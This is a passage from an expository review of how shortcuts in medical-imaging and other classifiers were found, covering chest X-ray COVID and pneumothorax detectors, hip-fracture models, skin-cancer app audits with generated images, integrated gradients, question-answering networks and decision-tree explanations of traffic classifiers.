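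| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the classifier performed equally well on internal data and on data from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the internal score, but the Indiana score did not improve. The Indiana estimates are imprecise, so the gap between the last two columns is much more certain than the decline in the last column.

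This intervention changes the training data instead of the image. It shows that the classifiers relied on something that differed between the hospitals, but it can't identify the visible cue. The heat maps suggested some candidates, but only for the other network.

### Rebuilt COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave and colleagues also edited the cues that their explanations identified. They worked with replicas because, as DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers usually publish directions for making a model and not the trained model itself. Training is partly random, so the same directions can produce different models, and the team therefore built hundreds of variants. Their findings are about a common way of building COVID-19 detectors, and any particular published model might have behaved somewhat differently.

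The first dataset was built in the usual way. Its 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays had been collected by other researchers from scientific papers and websites, and its negatives were the 112,120 NIH images, all taken before the pandemic. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain. But classifiers trained on either dataset did much worse on the other. Using images from a single region did not prevent this, perhaps because the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years.

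The researchers tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, generalised no better. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since pictures in scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas many people with a positive laboratory test have clear lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

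They made the heat maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares an image x with many reference images x′, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data, and gives pixel i the score

φ_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

where f is the classifier's output, α is a random number between 0 and 1 that blends the two images, and E is the average over references and blends. A pixel scores high if it differs from the references and if changing it in that direction raises the output.

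Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the side markers, as well as arrows and annotations that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. The map for one positive X-ray was brightest in the bottom corners, and the map for another highlighted only the diaphragm.

The researchers also trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays resemble the positive collection and the other to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators towards convincing changes. To discourage other changes, they added a penalty for failing to recover the original image after converting it and converting it back. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

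The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This shows that they depended on something the generators had changed, but it doesn't show which change mattered. The generators had learned from the two collections of images without input from the classifiers, so their changes alone show only which cues were available.

DeGrave and colleagues addressed this gap by swapping the side markers of two X-rays, one negative for COVID-19 and one positive. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they also made 1,000 random patch swaps. The reported p-values imply that only four of these raised the negative image's score by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more.

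The heat maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, the log odds rose by 6.57, again more than with all but four of 1,000 random patches. These edits confirm that markers and positioning could strongly affect the answer for a given image, but they don't measure how much of the classifiers' overall score came from each cue.

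### Whether an external test is enough

In both studies, tests on external data exposed the problem before any heat map did. DeGrave and colleagues still argue that testing on data from other hospitals is not enough, and that explanation should be a "prerequisite to clinical deployment".

DeGrave and colleagues argue that some cues, possibly including the patient's sex, still predict COVID-19 in new hospitals. Networks could also recognise in both datasets whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient from the front or the back. Technicians tend to use the front-entry view for patients who are too ill to get into the standard position, so that view could be associated with serious disease almost anywhere. The position of the shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained in the external test could therefore have come from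 shortcuts. Since half of the original performance had already disappeared in that test, the researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of it.

The general point is methodologically sound, but the evidence is stronger for some cues than for others. The researchers showed both that the classifiers responded to the shoulders and that this cue carried over. They showed only that a network can recognise sex and beam direction, which leaves open whether the COVID-19 classifiers did so.

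Explanation also solves only part of the problem. The heat maps highlighted the shoulders, but the evidence about sex came from networks trained specifically to recognise it. An examiner looking at a heat map that highlights the chest could hardly tell that the classifier was using the patient's sex.

A later British study shows how an external test might miss a shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 National Health Service hospitals. The AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on held-out images and from 0.65 to 0.78 at a Leeds hospital trust that had supplied no training data. These results were modest compared with the AUCs above 0.90 in many of the original papers, but nothing in the Leeds test suggested a shortcut.

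Heat maps of the best design nevertheless highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lungs. In the training data, 83% of positive images and 65% of negative ones used the front-entry view, and the classifier raised more false alarms on that view. A shortcut shared by British hospitals would produce roughly this pattern. However, the researchers didn't test this by editing any of the cues, and patients who need the front-entry view may also have other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19. Cropping the images to the lungs before training did not improve the results in Leeds.

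The same study shows that a failed external test can be hard to interpret. The AUCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.71 on a Spanish dataset, but some of the drop may reflect a difference in how positive X-rays were defined. The Spanish hospital counted an X-ray as positive only if the patient tested positive within 24 hours of it, while the British researchers used a window of several weeks.

### Chest drains and monitor wires

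Chest drains are stronger evidence that shortcuts can carry over between hospitals. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube to drain the air. A classifier can learn to recognise the tube. Zech and colleagues warned that models using cues like this "may even generalize well", because the treatment is common everywhere. In an emergency department, such a classifier could miss the patients who most need help, because they don't have a drain yet.

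In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured the effect in Zech's public copy of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the drains in the test set. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the positive test cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated.

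The radiologist needed only the held-out images, the classifier's answers and enough medical knowledge to see that the missed cases had something in common. This involved no heat map or external test. The method depends heavily on the radiologist, who might never notice a rare subgroup.

Doctors may insert drains mainly for larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, so the difference in AUC doesn't quite prove that the classifier used the drain. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. The classifiers they trained on two public datasets gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains, even when the patient had no pneumothorax.

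Olesen and colleagues also automated part of the search. They grouped X-rays by the activity in the classifier's last layers, ranked the groups by how far the predicted probabilities were from the true labels, and inspected the best and worst groups. This resembles SpRAy, except that it groups internal activity instead of heat maps and takes the errors into account. It recovered the chest drains and suggested a new cue for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung: the wires of heart monitors. They labelled 100 images from each group:

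| X-rays | Wires in the worst group | Wires in the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A classifier that treated wires as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern, doing well on diseased lungs with wires and making mistakes on healthy ones. If grouping by internal activity counts as post-hoc explanation, the wires are a cue first found through such explanation. But the classifiers were made for the study, and nobody erased the wires to confirm the finding.

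The drains also helped explain why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. Earlier researchers had found that training on equal numbers of each sex did not remove the gap. Among patients without a pneumothorax in one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both sexes in the test set, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

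Searches of this kind may miss subtle differences in how hospitals take their images. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so their internal activity may not separate images by these differences. Drains and wires are at least visible to a person who looks at the groups of images.

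The drain problem still affects how researchers choose their data. Some positive pneumothorax labels in the NIH images belong to patients who had already been treated, so *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

### Scanners in hip X-rays

When a scanner leaves traces all over an image, a heat map has no particular region to highlight. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for such traces by choosing their test patients carefully. They trained a classifier to find fractures in hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. They also trained models to predict five patient traits and 14 facts about hospital procedure from the same images, and all of them did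 better than chance. The model that identified the scanner had an AUC of 1.00.

The fracture classifier's AUC was 0.78. Facts about hospital procedure, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, predicted fractures better than this without any image (0.89). To see how much the classifier owed to such circumstances, the researchers paired each fracture X-ray with an X-ray of an unbroken hip from a similar patient:

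| What they matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner, department and other hospital procedures | 0.52 |

Once patients were matched on these circumstances, the classifier did barely better than guessing. An examiner who matched them only by age and sex, as many would, could have concluded that it worked. However, matching works only for circumstances that someone has recorded, and it doesn't identify what in the image revealed them.

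The classifier was also fairly crude. The researchers shrank the images, retrained only the final layer of an existing network and had just 572 fracture images to train on. When they applied the same test to another team's classifier, built in Adelaide, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That team had first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept much more detail. The Adelaide test was less demanding because there were fewer recorded circumstances to match, but the contrast at least shows that hip-fracture classifiers need not depend on the scanner. However, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide classifier detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

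Badgeley and colleagues argue that shortcuts matter even when they improve accuracy, because a doctor may count the same evidence twice. A doctor who knows that a patient has recently fallen may treat a high fracture score as separate evidence, although the score may already reflect the fall. In a simulation, a formula that combined the classifier's score with patient data as if they were independent had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and patient data together. The loss was small, but a doctor would have no way of knowing how much of the score was new information. The researchers think that if a system acts without a doctor, it may not matter whether anyone knows that its predictions draw on circumstances such as a fall.

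### Knee X-rays and beer

Researchers can also expose shortcuts by asking a model for a prediction that makes no medical sense. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, researchers there trained models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the models did surprisingly well. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the accuracy for refried beans "moderate". Knees are very unlikely to contain this information, so any success much above chance suggests a shortcut.

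The Dartmouth researchers attribute the results to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The models could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers also had heat maps, but they already knew something was wrong because the task was absurd. Trying to remove one cue achieved little because the models turned to another. This fits the finding that an average of 35.7 regions each revealed the NIH hospital, and it suggests that removing the first cue an explanation identifies will often not be enough.

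### Products in service

None of these studies examined a radiology product that hospitals were using on patients. There seems to be no report from 2025 or 2026 of anyone discovering a shortcut in such a product through a post-hoc explanation. Reports that describe how a problem was found mention external tests, complaints and recalls.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compares a commercial product's output with CT scans from several centres in two countries. Performance varied between centres, and the study recommends local testing and continued monitoring. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the known causes of false positives in pneumothorax software. But it groups them with skin folds and other lines that can resemble the edge of a collapsed lung, so these errors may not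 come from the shortcut that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

Recalls reveal little about shortcuts. *From model failure to system harm* reports that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been recalled, and describes links between recalls of radiology products and software defects. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* finds that recalls tend to come soon after clearance and mostly involve products without clinical validation.

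The lack of reported shortcuts is weak evidence that products don't have them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's database of adverse events can capture problems specific to AI. A hospital that notices a missed pneumothorax can report the miss, but to report the cause it would need to compare many patients with and without drains.

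## Altered images and skin-cancer classifiers

Anyone can install a skin-cancer classifier on a phone, so researchers can examine one without asking a hospital or manufacturer for access. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined two consumer apps and three other classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They used a generative model, a network that makes new images, to alter pictures of moles until each classifier changed its answer. Two dermatologists then recorded how the pictures had changed. An older study used a simpler method to expose a shortcut in a product approved in Europe. The researchers photographed moles with and without surgical ink on the skin.

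### Why heat maps work badly on moles

A heat map could reveal that a classifier relied on the copyright tag in horse photographs because the tag sat in a corner. With a mole, most of the evidence is within the mole itself. Dermatologists checking for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, look for dark pigment, several colours, an irregular network of pigment or a whitish-blue haze, and these can all overlap. If a heat map highlights the mole, the classifier might be using any of them. It might even treat a warning sign, such as dark pigment, as a sign of health. A heat map is equally poor at showing the effect of a photograph's tint, which covers the whole picture.

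According to DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), the team first tried three popular heat-map methods, one of which took about an hour of computing per picture. They learned only that the classifier might be focusing on the mole, and even that depended on the method. They also decided against concept scores, partly because they doubted that a single direction in a network's activity reliably represents a human concept.

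### Making a benign and a malignant version

The generator G takes a real picture x and a target score c, and produces an altered picture G(x, c) that the classifier f should give the score c. DeGrave and colleagues trained it to minimise

L = L_real + 3 · L_same + L_target

L_real is high when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the altered pictures from real ones. L_target is high when the classifier's score f(G(x, c)) is far from c. L_same keeps the altered picture close to the original, and for each picture it equals

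|x − G(x, f(x))| + |x − G(G(x, c), f(x))|

The first part penalises the generator for changing a picture when the target score matches the picture's existing score. The second part penalises it for failing to turn an altered picture back into the original. In practice, the researchers rounded scores to ten bands. For the audit, they made two versions of every picture, one with a target score of 0.05 ("benign") and one with a target score of 0.95 ("malignant").

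The classifier itself stays fixed, but its scores guide the generator throughout training, which was not the case for the chest X-ray generators.

This training can still produce misleading changes, and the researchers traced one cause to the discriminator. In the published method they adapted, the discriminator compared each altered picture with real pictures that had received a similar score. If those pictures often shared an irrelevant detail, the generator could make its output more convincing by adding that detail, even if the classifier ignored it. The researchers changed the discriminator to compare altered pictures with real pictures of every score.

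To test this fix, they trained a classifier on ordinary mole pictures, then trained the generators on data in which every melanoma picture had a red dot in the corner. The classifier had never seen the dot and was unlikely to depend on it. The original method still changed the dot between the benign and malignant versions, which would have misled an examiner. The revised method did not change it. This is good evidence for the fix, although it covers only one planted cue. The new discriminator removes an incentive to make irrelevant changes but does not prevent them.

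Comparing two altered versions with each other, rather than one with the original photograph, gives some further protection. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions will be blurred, so the blur will not look like a cue.

### Which classifiers the researchers could get

Some of the classifiers were meant for ordinary photographs and others for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. DeGrave and colleagues describe the five as follows:

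| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reconstruction of a famous academic model, using its original training data | Both |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Ordinary |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Ordinary |
| SIIM-ISIC | Simplified copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

The researchers extracted the two app models from the Android installation files, rebuilt each in their own software, and compared its outputs with the original's on 1,000 images. Scanoma's original and rebuilt scores had a correlation of 0.99. The rebuilt network from Smart Skin Cancer Detection matched exactly, but the researchers replaced the app's method of resizing photographs, which lowered the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.97. They therefore examined the apps' own networks, but not every step the apps apply to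 a customer's photograph.

Other developers declined to provide their models, which kept several prominent classifiers out of the audit. ModelDerm's developers had made the 2018 version public but declined to share the latest one because they planned to commercialise it. A later version received the CE mark, which allows a medical device to be sold in Europe. The audit's findings on the 2018 version may therefore not apply to the version that patients can use. The researchers could audit only classifiers that they could download, obtain or rebuild, so the five are not a random sample.

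Before generating any images, the team tested all five classifiers on DDI, a set of pictures from Stanford's clinics showing 282 melanomas and harmless look-alikes across a wide range of skin tones. DDI became public only after the team had obtained the classifiers, so none could have trained on it. None performed satisfactorily. Doctors had biopsied all these lesions, so the set probably contained more difficult cases than a phone app would usually receive. As with the COVID-19 detectors, an external test had already revealed a problem. But the test did not reveal which cues the classifiers used, and the researchers did not show afterwards that the cues they found had caused the poor results.

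### What the dermatologists saw

The researchers trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images and the other had 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card. The researchers discarded a pair if the classifier did not classify both versions as intended or if a dermatologist saw obvious flaws. They kept only photographs that passed for all five classifiers, so that every classifier was tested on the same images.

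This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, judged the pairs independently, without knowing which version was meant to look malignant or which classifier it came from. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a menu for the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new entries. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

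Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, as a doctor would expect, and so did a larger number of colours. On dermoscopic images, DeepDerm and the two apps also responded to irregular pigment networks, while SIIM-ISIC stood out for its response to the whitish-blue haze. All five classifiers therefore used some real signs of melanoma.

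The dermatologists also noted many differences outside the mole:

| Difference | Where it was prominent | Version in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker surrounding skin | Dermoscopic images, most classifiers | Depended on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | Ordinary photographs | Malignant |
| Brown spots nearby | Several classifiers | Depended on the classifier |
| Hair | Both kinds of image | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on ordinary photographs |
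| More textured skin | Scanoma and ModelDerm, dermoscopic images | Benign |

Pinker skin appeared in up to 42% of pairs, with the highest rate for SIIM-ISIC. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference on ordinary photographs. SIIM-ISIC also responded to darker photographs and cooler colours. For Smart Skin Cancer Detection, four of the five most common differences on ordinary photographs were in the surrounding skin: darker pigment, redness, brown spots and hair.

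Some of these cues may be legitimate. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. The thesis cites a later study that found sun damage around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. Doctors have no standard guideline for using brown spots in this way, but that alone doesn't make the spots a shortcut. Colour balance is much harder to defend as a cue because it depends on the camera and the lighting.

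Hair is harder to interpret. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests that one classifier's training data might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would make hair a sign of cancer, which could explain some of the results on ordinary photographs. It would not explain why hair usually appeared in the benign version of dermoscopic images.

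The altered images could also help explain individual mistakes. ModelDerm classified one melanoma as benign. The altered version it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, redder skin and less hair. Dermatologists would not normally take lighter pigment as a sign of melanoma, so the classifier seems to have used pigment, a relevant feature, in the wrong direction. However, the picture was dermoscopic, and ModelDerm had trained only on ordinary photographs.

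Agreement with dermatologists did not reliably indicate accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with them about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

### Testing colour and skin tone

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour directly, because software can change a photograph's tint without altering anything else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the earlier altered images. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't report how many diagnoses changed.

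SIIM-ISIC had the most pairs with a difference in pinkness, but the colour shift changed DeepDerm's scores the most. The frequency of a difference is therefore a poor measure of how much it affects the score. The frequency also depends on how easily the generator can draw the difference and how easily a person can see it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an effect, but not on how often it occurred.

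The evidence about darker surrounding skin is weaker. Earlier research had found that skin classifiers perform worse on dark skin, and the 2023 preprint presented the altered images as showing how this bias could arise. The thesis is more cautious. The darker skin could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings. When the researchers tried to separate these by changing the brightness of photographs, the results varied considerably with the method.

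For most of the other cues, the researchers had no reliable way to change one feature alone. Nobody could remove an irregular pigment network, for example, without affecting the rest of the mole. Colour was the only cue they confirmed convincingly, and that test has limited relevance to the phone apps because it used dermoscopic images, while the apps are meant for ordinary photographs. The audit is still one of the clearest cases in which explanation first revealed suspicious cues in models that the public was using.

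Daneshjou said that finding such problems would give developers a chance to correct them. In their accounts of the audit, neither Stanford HAI nor the Allen School mentions a reply from the developers or any change to the apps.

### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with a violet ink called gentian violet. Winkler and colleagues tested whether this ink affected a classifier approved for sale in Europe, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 lesions, of which 23 were melanomas and 107 were harmless moles, before and after marking the skin. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

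| Photographs | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Because the same moles appeared with and without ink, differences between patients cannot explain the result. The researchers suspect that many melanomas in the training images had ink marks, which is plausible because doctors are more likely to mark moles they plan to remove.

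The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which could have made the problem look minor. If ink raises the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike, their ranking can stay nearly the same while many harmless moles cross the threshold for an alarm. An examiner therefore needs to check the errors at the threshold doctors use.

A direct comparison established the effect of the ink. Heat maps also linked the blue markings to the false alarms, but they only supported this result. The researchers must have already suspected the ink, since they designed the experiment around it. A heat map could perhaps have raised the same suspicion, because ink, unlike a tint, has a definite location in the image.

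Cropping left 3 false alarms, fewer than the 17 in the unmarked photographs, so it did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else around the moles may have been misleading the classifier, or the classifier may have worked better when the mole filled more of the picture. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The researchers advised doctors to avoid ink in photographs meant for a classifier. In a follow-up on the same product, Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested whether scale bars in dermoscopic images were another possible cue, again by comparing different images of the same 130 lesions. The manufacturer now offers an optional heat map in the product's online version, which, according to FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro*, helps users see whether artefacts may have influenced the score. The heat map could help a doctor notice ink, but it is unlikely to reveal that the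 classifier is responding to colour balance.

In the ink study, Winkler and colleagues could count the extra false alarms, but they had to choose the cue in advance. The five-classifier audit by DeGrave and colleagues didn't require choosing cues beforehand, but it could not show how many errors most of the cues it found caused. The audit's method also reveals little about features that are rare in the pictures, such as surgical stitches, and it could miss ink marks for the same reason.

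### Eye photographs and other medical images

When a generator changes several features of an image at once, the examiner is left unsure which one mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a method that looks for separate features that each affect the classifier's answer. An examiner can then change one feature at a time and see how the classifier's score changes.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a Google Research team applied StylEx to photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays, across eight prediction tasks. Some were established medical tasks with known signs, which served as controls because a working method should recover those signs. Others were tasks that doctors are not trained to perform, such as detecting signs of disease elsewhere in the body from the front of the eye. For these,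 a panel of experts had to interpret the altered images without a standard list of signs.

Some cues may be hard to describe in words. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists find difficult. DeGrave recounts that other researchers tried to explain this by measuring features they had designed. They found a few that differed between the sexes, but these accounted for only part of the networks' performance, and it was unclear whether the networks used them. In an audit that uses altered images, a cue like this might be visible in every pair, but the experts might not record it because they would not know what to call it.

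Newer generators make more realistic pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, a 2025 study, used a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. Eye specialists could hardly distinguish the results from real images. Realism makes the pictures easier to interpret, but a realistic picture can still include changes that didn't affect the classifier.

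### What the generator can leave out or add

An examiner sees only the changes the generator can make. DeGrave and colleagues expected their generator to handle large changes of shape poorly, including changes in the size of a mole. If a classifier relied heavily on size, the altered images might show a change in colour instead, provided that was also enough to change the classifier's output. The examiner would then find that the classifier uses colour but miss that it relies more on size.

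A generator can also lose fine details. The original version failed to reproduce hairs and added straight lines that were not in the photographs. An audit with that version might never have identified hair as a cue. The improved version reproduced hairs, and when the researchers retrained one of its generators, the main differences between benign and malignant versions of an image stayed the same. This consistency is only partly reassuring, because every copy of a generator may miss the same details.

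StylEx includes a partial safeguard against missing details. Training penalises the generator if the classifier's score or the network's internal activity differs much between the original picture and the regenerated one. Dropping a detail that matters to the classifier would usually change the score, so the penalty encourages the generator to keep such details. It doesn't guarantee that the generator will present them as separate features that a person can recognise.

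A generator can also add false cues, such as the red dot in the original method. *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ in medical images, producing anatomy that matches no real condition. An examiner might conclude that the classifier depends on the organ's shape when the change was only a by-product. Confining the changes to a tumour or a mole would prevent some of these errors, but the examiner could then no longer discover background cues such as hair, brown spots or ink.

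The results also depend on the researchers' settings. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the penalty for changing an image until they could see clear differences between the two versions, going from 100 in the original method to 3. This was reasonable because dermatologists had to see the differences to describe them. But a classifier may also respond to changes too subtle for people to see, and an audit that relies on visible differences will miss them.

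## Shortcuts found in text, tabular, network and chemistry models

An examiner can often change one part of a question, data packet, molecule or patient record without altering the rest, which is harder to do with a feature of a mole in a photograph. Several of the studies below therefore include intervention tests. In one of them, the test contradicted an explanation that had reproduced the classifier's outputs perfectly. Nearly all of these models come from research papers, because public cases from products in service are rare.

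### Integrated gradients

The question-answering and chemistry studies both use a method called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares an input x with an uninformative baseline x′, such as a black image or an empty question, and gives feature i the score

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

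where F is the model's output. The program moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, measures at each step how sensitive the output is to feature i, and averages the results. It then multiplies by how far the feature moved. The expected gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays average the same quantity over many baselines.

An example shows why the steps are necessary. Suppose a model's output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so x appears not to matter. But on the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the output rose. In general, the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

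Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets certain reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected versions of the argument. Even a correct proof would leave some choices open. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to the first number. A rival method credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

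### Questions that a model hardly reads

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues applied integrated gradients to three published question-answering networks. One of them answers questions about photographs by choosing from the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data, so it is a classifier. When the question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". The attributions suggested that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". The network still answered "very" when the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

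Next, they deleted every word except "color" from all the test questions. The network kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%. But it kept 44.3% of that accuracy even when every question was empty, so most of the accuracy that remained with "color" alone came from the photograph.

A test with added phrases is more convincing, because it includes a control. Mudrakarta and colleagues put a meaningless phrase in front of every question. They built some phrases from words with high attributions and others from words with low ones:

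| Phrase added | Attribution of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

The three high-attribution phrases together reduced the network's accuracy to 19%, while the three low-attribution phrases reduced it to 46.9%, so the attributions had correctly indicated which words would lower accuracy more.

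The second network, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations to run on them. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", its operations included taking the first row, which gave the right answer only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on altered tables that other researchers had made. The network also tended to leave out the last row of medal tables, which usually contains the totals, so it could answer incorrectly when a table had no total row. When the researchers gave it no question, 36.9% of the operations it chose were the same as with the question.

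The third network answers questions about a passage of text, and its attributions helped predict which attacks would fail. An earlier team had tried to mislead such networks by adding a false sentence to the passage. These attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence contained no highly attributed noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time when it did contain one.

Some of the credit for these findings belongs to partial-input tests, which remove part of the input that should matter and check whether the model still scores well. These tests had already shown that networks that answer questions about photographs often choose an answer from a fragment of the question. The attributions identified the particular words that the network relied on. Some speech models also do well on the silence in a recording, as covered under "Confirming a suspected shortcut and removing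 it".

Mudrakarta and colleagues also had to exclude questions for which the network gave the same answer after they removed every word of the question, because integrated gradients is uninformative in those cases. The network ignored these questions most completely, so an examiner needs a partial-input test to find them. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) used such tests to show that newer networks, built on the widely used language model BERT, could still return some correct answers without any question.

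### Decision trees that imitate traffic classifiers

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, wanted an explanation of a whole classifier instead of one prediction at a time. Their program, Trustee, fits a decision tree to the classifier's answers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, so a network engineer can read it as a set of rules. Trustee works as follows:

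1. Run the classifier on its own training data and record its answers.
2. Draw a random sample, such as 30% of the data, and fit a tree to the classifier's answers for part of it.
3. Find cases in the rest of the sample where the tree and the classifier disagree, and add extra copies of these to the data with the classifier's answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree that best imitates the classifier.
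5. Cut this tree down to its k most heavily used branches, often 10.
6. Repeat the whole procedure about 10 times and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against a tree that depends on a lucky sample. In one test without this step, a few of the 50 trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

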